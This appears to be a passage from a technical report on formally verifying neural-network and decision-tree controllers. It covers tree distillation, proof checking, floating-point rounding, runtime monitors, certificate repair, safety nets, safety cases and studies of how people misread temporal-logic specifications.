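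Verifying a tree this way is easier than verifying a network, because a network's output varies across a box and the verifier has to bound it. In a leaf the action is a known number, so the verifier only has to bound the plant's motion. For example, the start box from the section on reachable sets has distances from 55 to 56 m and speeds from 19 to 20 m/s. From every state in this box, the four-leaf tree coasts for half a second and then brakes fully for half a second. The computed speeds then run from 16.5 to 17.5 m/s, the same 1 m/s spread as at the start. The same kind of calculation for the two-unit network gave a spread of 2.3 m/s.

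Bastani and colleagues measured how far the readings in Pong could shift before a controller changed its action. For the 769-node tree, this took under 3 seconds for each of five states. For a neural network, the 2017 verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and timed out on the fifth after an hour. Newer network verifiers would probably narrow the gap.

People can also repair a tree by hand. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests, but the verifier found that it could miss a ball near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues looked at the counterexample, added one node at the top of the tree, and then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The check took less than 5 seconds.

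Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) point out a disadvantage of trees in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*. A tree can give two similar states very different actions, while a network's output usually changes gradually. Suppose the car's start box runs from 58 to 62 m. After one step of coasting, the box runs from 48 to 52.5 m, across the 50 m threshold, so the verifier has to split it and follow the braking and coasting pieces separately. Over many steps the pieces can multiply until memory runs out. Schilling and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide safety over unlimited time for every tree-controlled system, even when the plant's equations are very simple.

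### Twelve failures in a hundred million

König and colleagues tested VIPER on cart-pole, the pole-balancing task. They distilled 21 trees with up to 128 leaves but could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of the trees, a search through 100 million random starts found failures. One tree scored almost perfectly and failed from only 12 of those starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about one chance in 8,000 of finding a failure. Bastani and colleagues had proved their cart-pole tree safe for only the first 10 steps, using a linear approximation of the plant, which does not rule out later failures.

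*VESPA* mainly repairs trees, starting with ones trained directly rather than distilled from a network. When the verifier finds an unsafe piece, its program traces the piece back to earlier states, starts half of the new training runs there, and verifies the retrained tree. On cart-pole this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The verifier proved no tree safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The average score also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

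The results were better for a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the program ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. The same loop without counterexamples succeeded in 46 runs, so much of the gain came from training further and checking again. The car has two state variables, compared with four for cart-pole.

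### Verifying a tree but flying the network

Farooq and Iqbal distilled networks that steer a team of drones on a 20 × 20 grid into decision trees. The drones exchange messages and have to capture three targets without colliding. Each drone's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes and a depth of 15, so it applies at most 15 tests before choosing an action. Fidelity was 97.9%. Increasing the depth to 20 enlarged the tree to about 4,200 internal nodes but raised fidelity only to 98.3%. The trees also needed 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, because fidelity on the raw observations was only 78.2%.

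PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in finite models, then checked 18 requirements for five drones in 52 minutes. The trees met 16, including all five on safety. The computed collision probability was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The drones missed one requirement because they captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%.

These figures apply to a model of the trees, but Farooq and Iqbal intend the networks to fly the drones. Since the bound on the difference between the trees and the networks is useless, they simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. This result is reassuring, but it is test evidence that they could have obtained without the trees.

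The model also contains estimates. PRISM examines two drones at a time and represents the others by behaviour recorded in 1,000 runs. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error from this step at 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total. They write that the collision probability would still be well below 1%, but this worst-case error alone exceeds 1%.

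### A tree that outperformed its teacher

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural network into a decision tree with 199 nodes, 100 of them leaves. The network prevents overloads in a simulated power grid by switching connections at substations. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states and one of the network's top three in 99.9%. In 100 three-week episodes, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59, the network in 37, and a controller that did nothing in 3.

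The comparison somewhat favors the tree, because the network was only partly trained and sampled its actions from its learned probabilities, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The tree is also a poor explanation of the network, because it mostly tests which elements are connected to which busbar, while the network relies mainly on line loads. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree's rules may not work when the connections are the same but the loads differ.

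In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its thermal limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so this did not count as a failure. Dmitruka and Freivalds did no formal verification and call the tree an "interpretable controller candidate, not a safety-certified system".

### Pruning

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that distilled trees often remain too complex for people to understand. Their most successful method counts how often the controller visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and tests the smaller tree, keeping it if the average score has not fallen too far. On a lunar-landing task, this cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32. The tree's score fell from 90% to 78% of the network's, with a dip to 52% at 121 leaves, and scores varied widely between runs.

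Removing rarely visited nodes can make a tree unsafe, so a pruned tree needs a new proof. If few cars arrive faster than 10 m/s, the leaf that applies full braking is rarely used, and deleting it barely changes the average score. But the next car that arrives at 15 m/s will hit the obstacle.

The table compares distilled trees, before pruning, with the networks they imitate. The half-cheetah and the walker are simulated running and walking robots.

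| Task | Leaves | Tree's score relative to network | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 100 | 123% | Dmitruka and Freivalds |
| Pong | 385 | 100% | Bastani and colleagues |
| Cart-pole | at most 1,024 | 98% | Ringer and Tokic |
| Half-cheetah | 4,879 | 96% | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah | at most 1,024 | 56% | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walker | at most 1,024 | 46% | Ringer and Tokic |

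The two half-cheetah trees imitate different networks, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

### Should controllers be readable from the start?

Dmitruka and Freivalds cite a 2019 article in which Rudin urges people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. They report growing support for this view when the two kinds of model perform comparably. With a readable controller, a reviewer can trace any action to a few tests, an engineer can fix a fault by changing one of them, and the proof covers the controller that actually runs.

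The opposing view is that trees stop being readable at the sizes that hard tasks require. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each test needs five hours to read one drone's 1,800 nodes, and is unlikely to remember how they fit together. Farooq and Iqbal themselves suggest auditing safety-critical subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes. Small trees can also perform much worse, as happened with the walker. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) similarly notes that a distilled tree performs poorly whenever a tree is a poor approximation of the network.

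A small tree may still work even when distillation produces a large one. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) searches for tree controllers directly, without a network to imitate. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that no single type of controller offers the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task. Leaf count is also not a reliable measure of readability, which only experiments with readers can establish.

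Leaves with a single fixed action can also make control jerky. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, distilled a controller for a pole on a cart into a tree of depth 7. The tree balanced the pole in all 50 test episodes, but it kept reversing the force rapidly, which could wear out real hardware. Putting a formula in each leaf gives smoother control but adds to what the reviewer must read and the verifier must bound.

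A tree that nobody can read can still be worth using because it may be easier to verify than a network. Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, cite evidence that ensembles, which add up the scores of many trees, learn controllers about as well as networks and are easier to verify. The argument for trees is then that verification takes less computing time, and the reviewer still depends on a verifier, as she does with a neural certificate.

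Engineers should therefore try a small tree before they accept a network when the plant has a few meaningful state variables and a short list of actions, like the braking car. For a walking robot, current evidence favours keeping the network and making the rule that limits it readable. If the controller works from camera images, a tree that tests individual pixels does not help. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree positions and speeds instead of the screen. On a real car, a network would probably have to supply those numbers, and a proof about the tree would not cover that network's mistakes.

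## From a proof on paper to the running machine

A car can crash even though a verifier has reported its controller safe. The camera may make errors, the verifier may have a bug, the car's computer rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact, and the road may not behave like the model.

### Letting a second program check the proof

A reviewer can confirm a verifier's counterexample by running the network on that input, but has no such check when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out that verifiers have been found to contain errors. They extended the verifier Marabou so that when it reports that no counterexample exists, it also writes out a proof.

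The two-unit braking network is small enough to show how this works. It computes max(0, s) − max(0, s + 5), where s = v − 0.4p. Suppose we ask whether it ever brakes at 4 m/s² or less when the car is 30 to 40 m away and moving at 18 to 20 m/s. Each unit is either off or on, and in each case every constraint on a counterexample is linear. The proof rules out three cases:

1. The first unit is off, so v − 0.4p ≤ 0. The question also requires −v ≤ −18 and p ≤ 40. If we add the first two inequalities and 0.4 times the third, v and p cancel and 0 ≤ −2 remains, which is false.
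2. The first unit is on and the second is off, so −s ≤ 0 and s ≤ −5. Their sum is 0 ≤ −5.
3. Both units are on, so the output a is −5. A counterexample needs −a ≤ 4, and adding a ≤ −5 gives 0 ≤ −1.

The written proof consists of the case splits and the multipliers, which are 1, 1 and 0.4 in the first case. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), a checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the number left on the right-hand side is negative. It must also confirm that the cases cover every on/off combination. The multipliers are a witness, like the odd ring in the colouring puzzle, so it doesn't matter how the verifier found them.

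Isac and colleagues tested this on research networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, and writing them added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a proof was usually much faster than the original verification.

A proof's size can be a bigger problem than time. Each case needs up to one multiplier for each equation that describes the network, and a network with 300 hidden units has about 600 equations when all its units are on. At eight bytes per multiplier, that is about 5 kB per case, so a proof with a million cases would take about 5 GB. The method also covers only piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks, and not those that use tanh.

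### Who checks the checker

The first checker for these proofs was a C++ program that rounded its numbers, so it could make mistakes. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote it in Imandra, a theorem prover that can also run programs. The new checker computes with exact numbers. They proved in Imandra that if the checker's core accepts the multipliers for a case, the constraints in that case have no solution. They believe it is the first checker for neural network proofs with a formally verified core.

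In the braking example, the verified core covers the three additions but not the claim that these three cases are the only ones. Desmartin and colleagues have proved several of the properties needed for that claim but have not yet verified the whole program. The new checker also handles large proofs less well than the C++ version, a trade-off they expected in return for reliability.

Verifying Marabou itself would remove the need for a checker. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) considers this nearly infeasible because a mature verifier is a large library that runs on several platforms. A checker helps only if it is much simpler than the verifier and has strong guarantees about its own code.

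The proof assistant Lean uses the same design for mathematics in general. A small program called the kernel rechecks every step of a finished proof, and Lean's automation, its libraries and any language model that writes proofs all sit outside it. A bug outside the kernel can make a proof fail, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. This is why Cao and colleagues could safely let a language model write proofs for LLM2Cert. A reviewer still has to trust the kernel and read the theorem's statement. She should also ask Lean to list the axioms the proof uses, which will show whether the author skipped any step with a placeholder.

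A certificate may depend on several programs with different standards of proof. In the example with the disc-shaped safe set, SMT solvers settled all but one of the conditions. If a formula is too long to check by hand, a reviewer would rely on those solvers, which are much larger than Lean's kernel. She also has to trust the external software that KeYmaera X uses.

### What the verifier actually reads

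Even a checked proof can be about the wrong network or property. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that most verifiers read the network from a file in the ONNX exchange format and the property from a file in the VNN-LIB language. Neither format has a precise mathematical definition. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence that doesn't specify the calculation. The verifier and the car's software could therefore interpret the same file differently.

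The property file is also hard to review. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, one line of mathematics about an image classifier becomes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

Units are another source of error. Developers often scale a network's inputs to lie between −1 and 1, so a speed between 0 and 20 m/s enters the network as v/10 − 1. The condition v ≥ 18 must then appear in the file as "input at least 0.8". If an engineer writes 18 instead, no permitted input satisfies the condition. The verifier correctly reports that there is no counterexample, and a proof checker confirms it, but the result doesn't show that the car is safe. Cordeiro and colleagues recommend writing the property in a higher-level language, such as Daggitt and colleagues' Vehicle, and generating the files from it.

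### Rounded arithmetic

Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A controller that brakes when this sum exceeds 0.6 would brake in the first case but not the second.

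*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows how rounding can break a simple property. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual format for neural networks, an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and a slightly larger input gives about 0.93749994. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the deployed network.

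For the braking car, the rounding errors are tiny but still break the proof. The barrier p − v²/10 requires the network to brake at exactly 5 m/s² on the parabola. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two-unit network's output near 40 m and 20 m/s can come out as −4.9999995. The margin then shrinks at about two millionths of a metre per second, so the boundary condition fails. Replacing the barrier with p − v²/9.998, which relies on braking of only 4.999 m/s², fixes this and adds only 8 mm to the required distance at 20 m/s. The verifier still needs a proof that rounding never changes the output by more than the 0.001 m/s² this allows.

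One way to obtain such a proof is to verify the program that computes the network, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs for which the correct answers are known. The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no usable answer for the rest, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer. Supplying code for mathematical functions such as tanh, which some verifiers did not fully support, barely helped.

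Some of these tools improved a great deal between 2023 and 2024, after the benchmark's first version came out. But a reviewer should not yet accept a verdict from one of them as the only evidence that a network's code is safe.

The alternative is to prove a property of the ideal network and add a bound on the effect of rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) does this for classifiers. The goal is to show that changing an input by a distance of at most ε doesn't change the predicted class. The method first bounds how fast the ideal network's scores can change with the input. It then calculates how far rounding can move the scores at any input within ε, and certifies the prediction only if the winning score's lead is large enough to cover both effects.

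The check takes milliseconds per input. On all but one of the image and tabular tasks, allowing for rounding reduced the share of inputs certified only slightly. The loss was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but measuring the network in higher precision before deployment recovered most of it. Murray proved the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the Python program that runs the check is not verified.

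Murray also searched three normally trained image classifiers for cases in which rounding invalidates a certificate for an ideal network. The search found them only for changes of about two millionths or less, far below the usual values of ε. Rounding is therefore unlikely to be the most serious gap for an ordinary network with a comfortable margin, but a proof in ideal arithmetic can't establish that the margin is big enough.

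Murray's networks are classifiers, but the same approach could apply to a controller, with the rounding bound treated as one more disturbance on its output. A barrier that tolerates a disturbance of that size would then also be valid for the deployed network.

### Checking the certificate ahead of the vehicle

When a certificate is too large to verify in full, it may still be possible to check it around the states the system is about to reach. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that does this while the system runs. The monitor works with a neural barrier function and needs the limits on the controller's commands but not the controller's weights.

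At every step, the monitor computes a set containing all the states the system could reach within a chosen time. If this set contains no unsafe state, the monitor checks nothing more. Otherwise it checks the certificate's boundary region by region, much as Ren and colleagues' program does, but only the parts the system could reach within that time. If a check fails, a fallback controller takes over.

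The monitor has to look ahead for the time the fallback needs plus two control steps, because each check takes up to one step and its result has to remain valid until the next check has finished. A car at 20 m/s needs 4 seconds to stop, so with steps of 0.1 s the monitor should look at least 4.2 seconds ahead.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another. The state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity, and the controller acts every 0.1 s. The table compares a full check before launch with the monitor's warnings in 323 runs from random starting states.

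| Certificate (layers × units) | Full check before launch | Runs with a warning, 4 s lookahead | Runs with a warning, 20 s lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 8 | safe, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × 8 | safe, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 × 16 | no result after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 × 16 | unsafe, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average, even with a lookahead of 20 seconds. It found faults in the certificate that the full check could not settle. But with a lookahead of 4 seconds, it missed the faults in nearly all runs because the satellite was not yet near the part of the boundary where the certificate fails. A run without warnings is therefore weak evidence that the certificate is valid. A warning also does not mean that an accident was coming, since the monitor checks every state the satellite could reach, including many it would never visit.

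Near the boundary of the safe set, the monitor may have to check many regions at once and could run out of time. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the fallback may come too late if the system is already about to leave the safe set.

The monitor still predicts the motion with a model, so an error in the model, such as a brake limit that is too high for a wet road, can make the monitor wrong too. Detecting such errors requires separately comparing the model's predictions with measurements. If the model predicts that 0.1 s of full braking will reduce the speed by 0.5 m/s, a measured drop of only 0.3 m/s shows that the proof no longer applies.

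### Repairing a certificate on site

A vehicle's surroundings can change even when the model of the vehicle is right. A rock might fall onto the route of an inspection robot, creating unsafe states that the original certificate doesn't cover. A supervising program could steer the robot around the rock, but it would have to do so on every trip. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the certificate once, and only near the new obstacle.

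Their program draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it tries three repairs, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. It keeps the controller and all but the last layer of the certificate. The last layer is a weighted sum, so the barrier conditions are linear in its weights, and a linear program can find new ones quickly.
2. If no weights work, it adjusts the controller as well.
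3. If that fails too, it trains a new controller and a new certificate for the box.

The program imposes the conditions on a grid of states, with an extra margin to cover the states in between. Finally, it checks the places where the system can enter or leave the box. Without this check, a path could leave the old safe set when one certificate replaces the other.

Lv and colleagues tested the method on four systems, adding five obstacles to each, one after another, and it succeeded every time. The repair for the first obstacle took 50 and 68 seconds on the two fastest systems, 322 seconds on a car that must climb out of a valley, and 932 seconds on a pendulum. Later repairs were faster because the program could start from the previous one, and the third took between 11 and 86 seconds. Retraining the whole controller and certificate usually did not succeed within its two-hour limit. When retraining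 did succeed, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average. After five obstacles, the controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than that of the original controller.

A vehicle can't rely on such a repair in an emergency, because a car at 20 m/s covers 220 m in the 11 seconds the repair takes. It needs another way to stop or steer clear first. The method suits places such as mines, where an obstacle stays put and the same vehicle passes it many times. In 200 runs of one system with three obstacles, repair took 96 seconds in total. A supervising program that corrected unsafe actions took 573 seconds and intervened 1,354 times, and 3% of its runs still failed.

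The size of the box also matters. On the valley car and the pendulum, a box 40% smaller than the default left too little room, and the repair failed. A box 40% larger forced the program to retrain, which took about 7 and 14 minutes. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle. They assume the vehicle's sensors detect the obstacle and report its position correctly.

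### Safety nets and fallback controllers

A fallback controller lets engineers use a network that fails in known places. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the system, and a simpler verified one takes over when a monitor detects danger. For the braking car, the fallback is full braking, which works as long as the switch happens while the margin is still positive. Other systems, such as aircraft that cannot stop in the air, have no such obvious fallback.

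*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applies this idea to two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. For both, engineers have computed a large lookup table with the right advisory for each situation. Neural networks can compress the table but get some entries wrong. The developers run the networks on every entry and copy each one the networks get wrong, with its correct advisory, into a smaller table called the safety net. In flight, the program checks the safety net first and uses a network only if the situation isn't there.

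| System | Share of entries the networks get right | Size of networks | Size of safety net | Time per advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | 20 µs |
| Climbing and descending | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221 MiB | 46 µs |

A pure lookup table for the full-size collision-avoidance system needs at least 4 GiB, even after heavy reduction, while a recent flight computer has 512 MB of memory. Both safety nets would fit in that memory. The system has to issue an advisory only once a second, so computing time is not a problem. Training took 77 hours for the turning system and 269 hours for the other system.

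The safety net makes every answer correct at the entries of the table, but real aircraft are usually between entries. The program rounds each situation to the nearest entry, which can be dangerous. Suppose a table for the braking car has entries for whole metres and whole metres per second, and the car acts every 0.1 s. At 38 m and 19 m/s the margin is 1.9 m, so the table may correctly allow the car to coast for one step, which uses up exactly 1.9 m. A car 37.7 m away at 19.4 m/s rounds to the same entry, but after coasting for one step it is less than 35.8 m from the obstacle and needs 37.6 m to stop. Rounding distances down and speeds up would prevent this, although the car would brake earlier. With several aircraft angles and speeds, there may be no direction of rounding that is always safe.

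An earlier safety net avoided the problem with a proof that the network agreed with the table across whole boxes of situations, but the proof covered only one fixed speed for each aircraft.

"Correct" also means only that the answer matches the original table. Engineers computed that table from a model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, so any mistake in the model would carry over into the safety net. The turning system assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and the other system leaves out the fastest climbs and descents. Covering the full range of the turning system's real counterpart would take about 20,000 times as many entries per network, and the safety net would grow too.

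## What reviewers are asked to accept, and whether they can read it

A proof checker saves people from checking the proof themselves, but someone still has to decide whether it proves the right thing. For the braking car, someone must confirm that the unsafe states include every crash, that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², and that the network in the car is the one the verifier examined. The certificate can't establish these conditions because they depend on the car and the road.

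### Who judges what

The design engineer defines the unsafe states. Suppose the distance sensor sits behind the windscreen, 1.5 m back from the front bumper. The car touches the obstacle at p = 1.5, but the engineer has defined the unsafe set as p < 0. A car that brakes fully along the parabola p = v²/10 then hits the obstacle at about 3.9 m/s, even though every condition of the barrier proof holds. The right barrier for this car is p − 1.5 − v²/10. A verifier would not detect the mistake, and someone other than the engineer who made it is better placed to find it.

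An independent assessor, who works for another department or company, therefore compares the certificate with the actual product. She looks at where the sensor is mounted. She asks for the brake tests behind b = 5 and checks that they cover the roads on which the manufacturer will allow the car to drive. She also checks that the proof covers the network in the car, because developers retrain often and a proof about the old weights does not apply to the new ones. She can compare the two weight files by their checksums, which are short numbers computed from a file's contents.

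A regulator decides whether the public should bear the remaining risk and what evidence the manufacturer must supply. Understanding what the proof leaves out matters more to her than understanding how it works. The car's proof assumes the obstacle stands still, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road 15 m ahead.

The operator probably never sees the certificate, but some of its assumptions depend on what she does. If a 1,400 kg car tows a 600 kg trailer without brakes, the same braking force slows it at only 3.5 m/s², and the stopping distance at 20 m/s grows from 40 m to 57 m. The proof then no longer applies, and the driver will know this only if the manual forbids such trailers.

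### Safety cases and official requirements

Manufacturers collect these judgements in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular surroundings. For the braking car, the top claim might be that it does not hit stationary obstacles on dry roads at up to 20 m/s. The argument would rest on smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

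- The closed loop never leaves the set p ≥ v²/10 in the model (a verifier's result or a checked proof).
- The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² on every dry road where the car may drive (track tests).
- The measured distance is never too long by more than the proof allows (sensor tests).
- The installed network is the verified one (matching checksums).

The mathematical certificate supports only the first of these claims, and if any one fails, so does the top claim.

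Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to the claims and evidence that support it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes one for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that combines networks with a table of corrections. The argument's central step is to treat the original lookup table as the formal specification. If the combined system agrees with the table everywhere, engineers have verified every requirement exhaustively. A reviewer can follow this argument without knowing anything about neural networks, but she has to accept that the table gives good advice.

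The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA have both issued initial guidance on learned systems. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA's concept paper adds phases for training and for verifying the trained model to the usual development process. EASA expects applicants to quantify how well the model generalises beyond its training data, verify it against a formal specification, and show that it behaves stably throughout its design conditions, including rare combinations of them.

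Statistical bounds from test runs address the first of these expectations, while the other two call for something closer to the proofs in this report. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* concludes that testing alone cannot meet these expectations, and cites a review of certification methods which found that no single method suffices at every level of criticality. Formal verification, monitoring during operation and restrictions on the design each meet only some of the objectives. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes AS6983, a standard for learned systems in aviation, as forthcoming from a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE.

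Road-vehicle standards rely on safety cases too. ISO 26262, which deals with faults in a car's electronics and software, requires one. It lists formal verification among the methods for checking software units but does not require it. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving products, is organised around a safety case.

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that bear on readability, though it does not prescribe formal proof. Providers will have to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

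All of this assumes that a reviewer who reads a formal specification understands what it permits. Several research groups have tested whether people do.

### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

The most direct test of readability concerns signal temporal logic, a language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time. Its main operators are G, meaning "at every moment", and F, meaning "at some moment", each applied over a time interval. For the braking car, G[0,10](p ≥ 0) means the distance stays non-negative for the next 10 seconds, and F[0,10](v = 0) means the car stands still at some moment in that time.

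Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether F[0,10](v = 0), which requires the car to stand still at some moment in the next 10 seconds, is enough to prevent a crash in that time. The formula permits a car that starts 50 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, stops after 4 seconds with 10 m to spare, then accelerates at 2 m/s² and hits the obstacle about 3 seconds later. A reviewer who pictures only a car that brakes and stays stopped might approve the formula. To answer correctly, she has to consider every run it permits, including runs that no sensible driver would choose.

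In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave tasks of this kind to 62 people, some from the general public and others from research groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Each task showed a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification that restricted how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, which meant avoiding the red players, reaching the flag and bringing it home. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan that met it would let blue lose. Everyone first read an explanation of the notation and did practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. They earned more money for each correct answer.

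Participants judged an average of 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time without reading would have averaged 15 correct answers, more than the participants did.

Participants approved valid specifications more often than not, but they did the same with specifications that allowed blue to lose. In a safety review, this tendency is worse than a tendency to reject, because it lets faulty specifications through. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped looking once they found it, like the reviewer who pictured the car stopping.

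Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were highly confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28), and scores varied a good deal among the familiar participants. An assessor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that she has read a specification correctly, even if she is an expert.

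Siu and colleagues also compared three ways of presenting a specification: the raw formula, English text with each condition on its own indented line, and a decision tree. They found no significant difference in accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the only source of difficulty, since the text version had none. Participants were not significantly less accurate on longer or more deeply nested specifications, but there was a slight trend in that direction, and all the specifications were short, with at most 49 symbols.

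The experiment does not measure how well professional assessors work. Its participants were new to the task and risked only a smaller payment, whereas an assessor who approves a faulty braking system may face legal consequences. Siu and colleagues also point out that experts in formal methods seldom check specifications by hand. The sample included only 13 of these experts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for them. Even so, after this experiment, anyone who calls a specification readable should have to provide evidence.

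Siu and colleagues searched one database for publications from 2012 to 2022 that connected temporal logic with interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors, and only three cited social-science research to support it. The assumption that people can interpret these specifications is still common. Roy and Huang (2026) open *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* by calling temporal logics compact and interpretable, although they also describe writing a specification as error-prone, especially for non-experts.

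### How people misread temporal logic

Researchers have studied the mistakes people make when reading linear temporal logic, a simpler relative that treats time as a sequence of steps and has no numerical intervals. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their work after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic in a talk and nobody noticed, although some of the audience knew the subject. They surveyed students on a university logic course in three successive years, along with 29 researchers who had used the logic before, most of them in formal methods.

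The table gives the share of wrong answers in the later rounds, when the participants translated between formulas and English.

| Group | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 (57) | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 (29) | 15% | 28% |
| Students thinking aloud, 2022 (11) | 24% | 47% |

Reading the formulas was easier than writing them, which helps reviewers a little. But the researchers misread one formula in seven, and a reviewer who does the same has about a 54% chance of misreading at least one in a list of five, if her errors are independent.

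Two of the misconceptions would be dangerous in a safety review. The most common one when people wrote formulas concerned G, which means "always". A formula without G constrains only the first step, but people often assumed that it applied throughout. Suppose an engineer wants the car to brake whenever the obstacle is less than 50 m away and writes p < 50 → brake instead of G(p < 50 → brake). If the car starts at 60 m, p < 50 is false at the first step, so the formula is true whatever the controller does later. A verifier would prove it for a network that never brakes, and a reviewer who mentally adds the missing "always" would accept the proof.

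The other misconception concerns "until". The formula "x until y" requires that y eventually happens, but half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven students in 2022 overlooked this when they translated formulas into English. If a safety proof assumes that the car brakes until the driver takes over, it formally also assumes that the driver does take over at some point. A reviewer with this misconception would not notice the second assumption, and so would not ask what happens if the driver is asleep.

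Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of these data in which people judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Accuracy was higher than in their own experiment, which is not surprising, because there were only two possible answers, each question concerned one sequence instead of all of them, and every participant already knew the logic. But the same weakness appeared, in that right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones except when the sequence violated the formula.

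Older experiments with the specification language Z, which Siu and colleagues summarise, support the same conclusion. Computer scientists trained in Z often relied on habits from everyday language instead of the rules of logic, especially when a specification mentioned familiar objects. Years of experience were the best predictor of accuracy. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. In another study, students on a specification course recognised 89% of the symbols but interpreted only 63% of the incomplete operations correctly.

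### Training and better presentation

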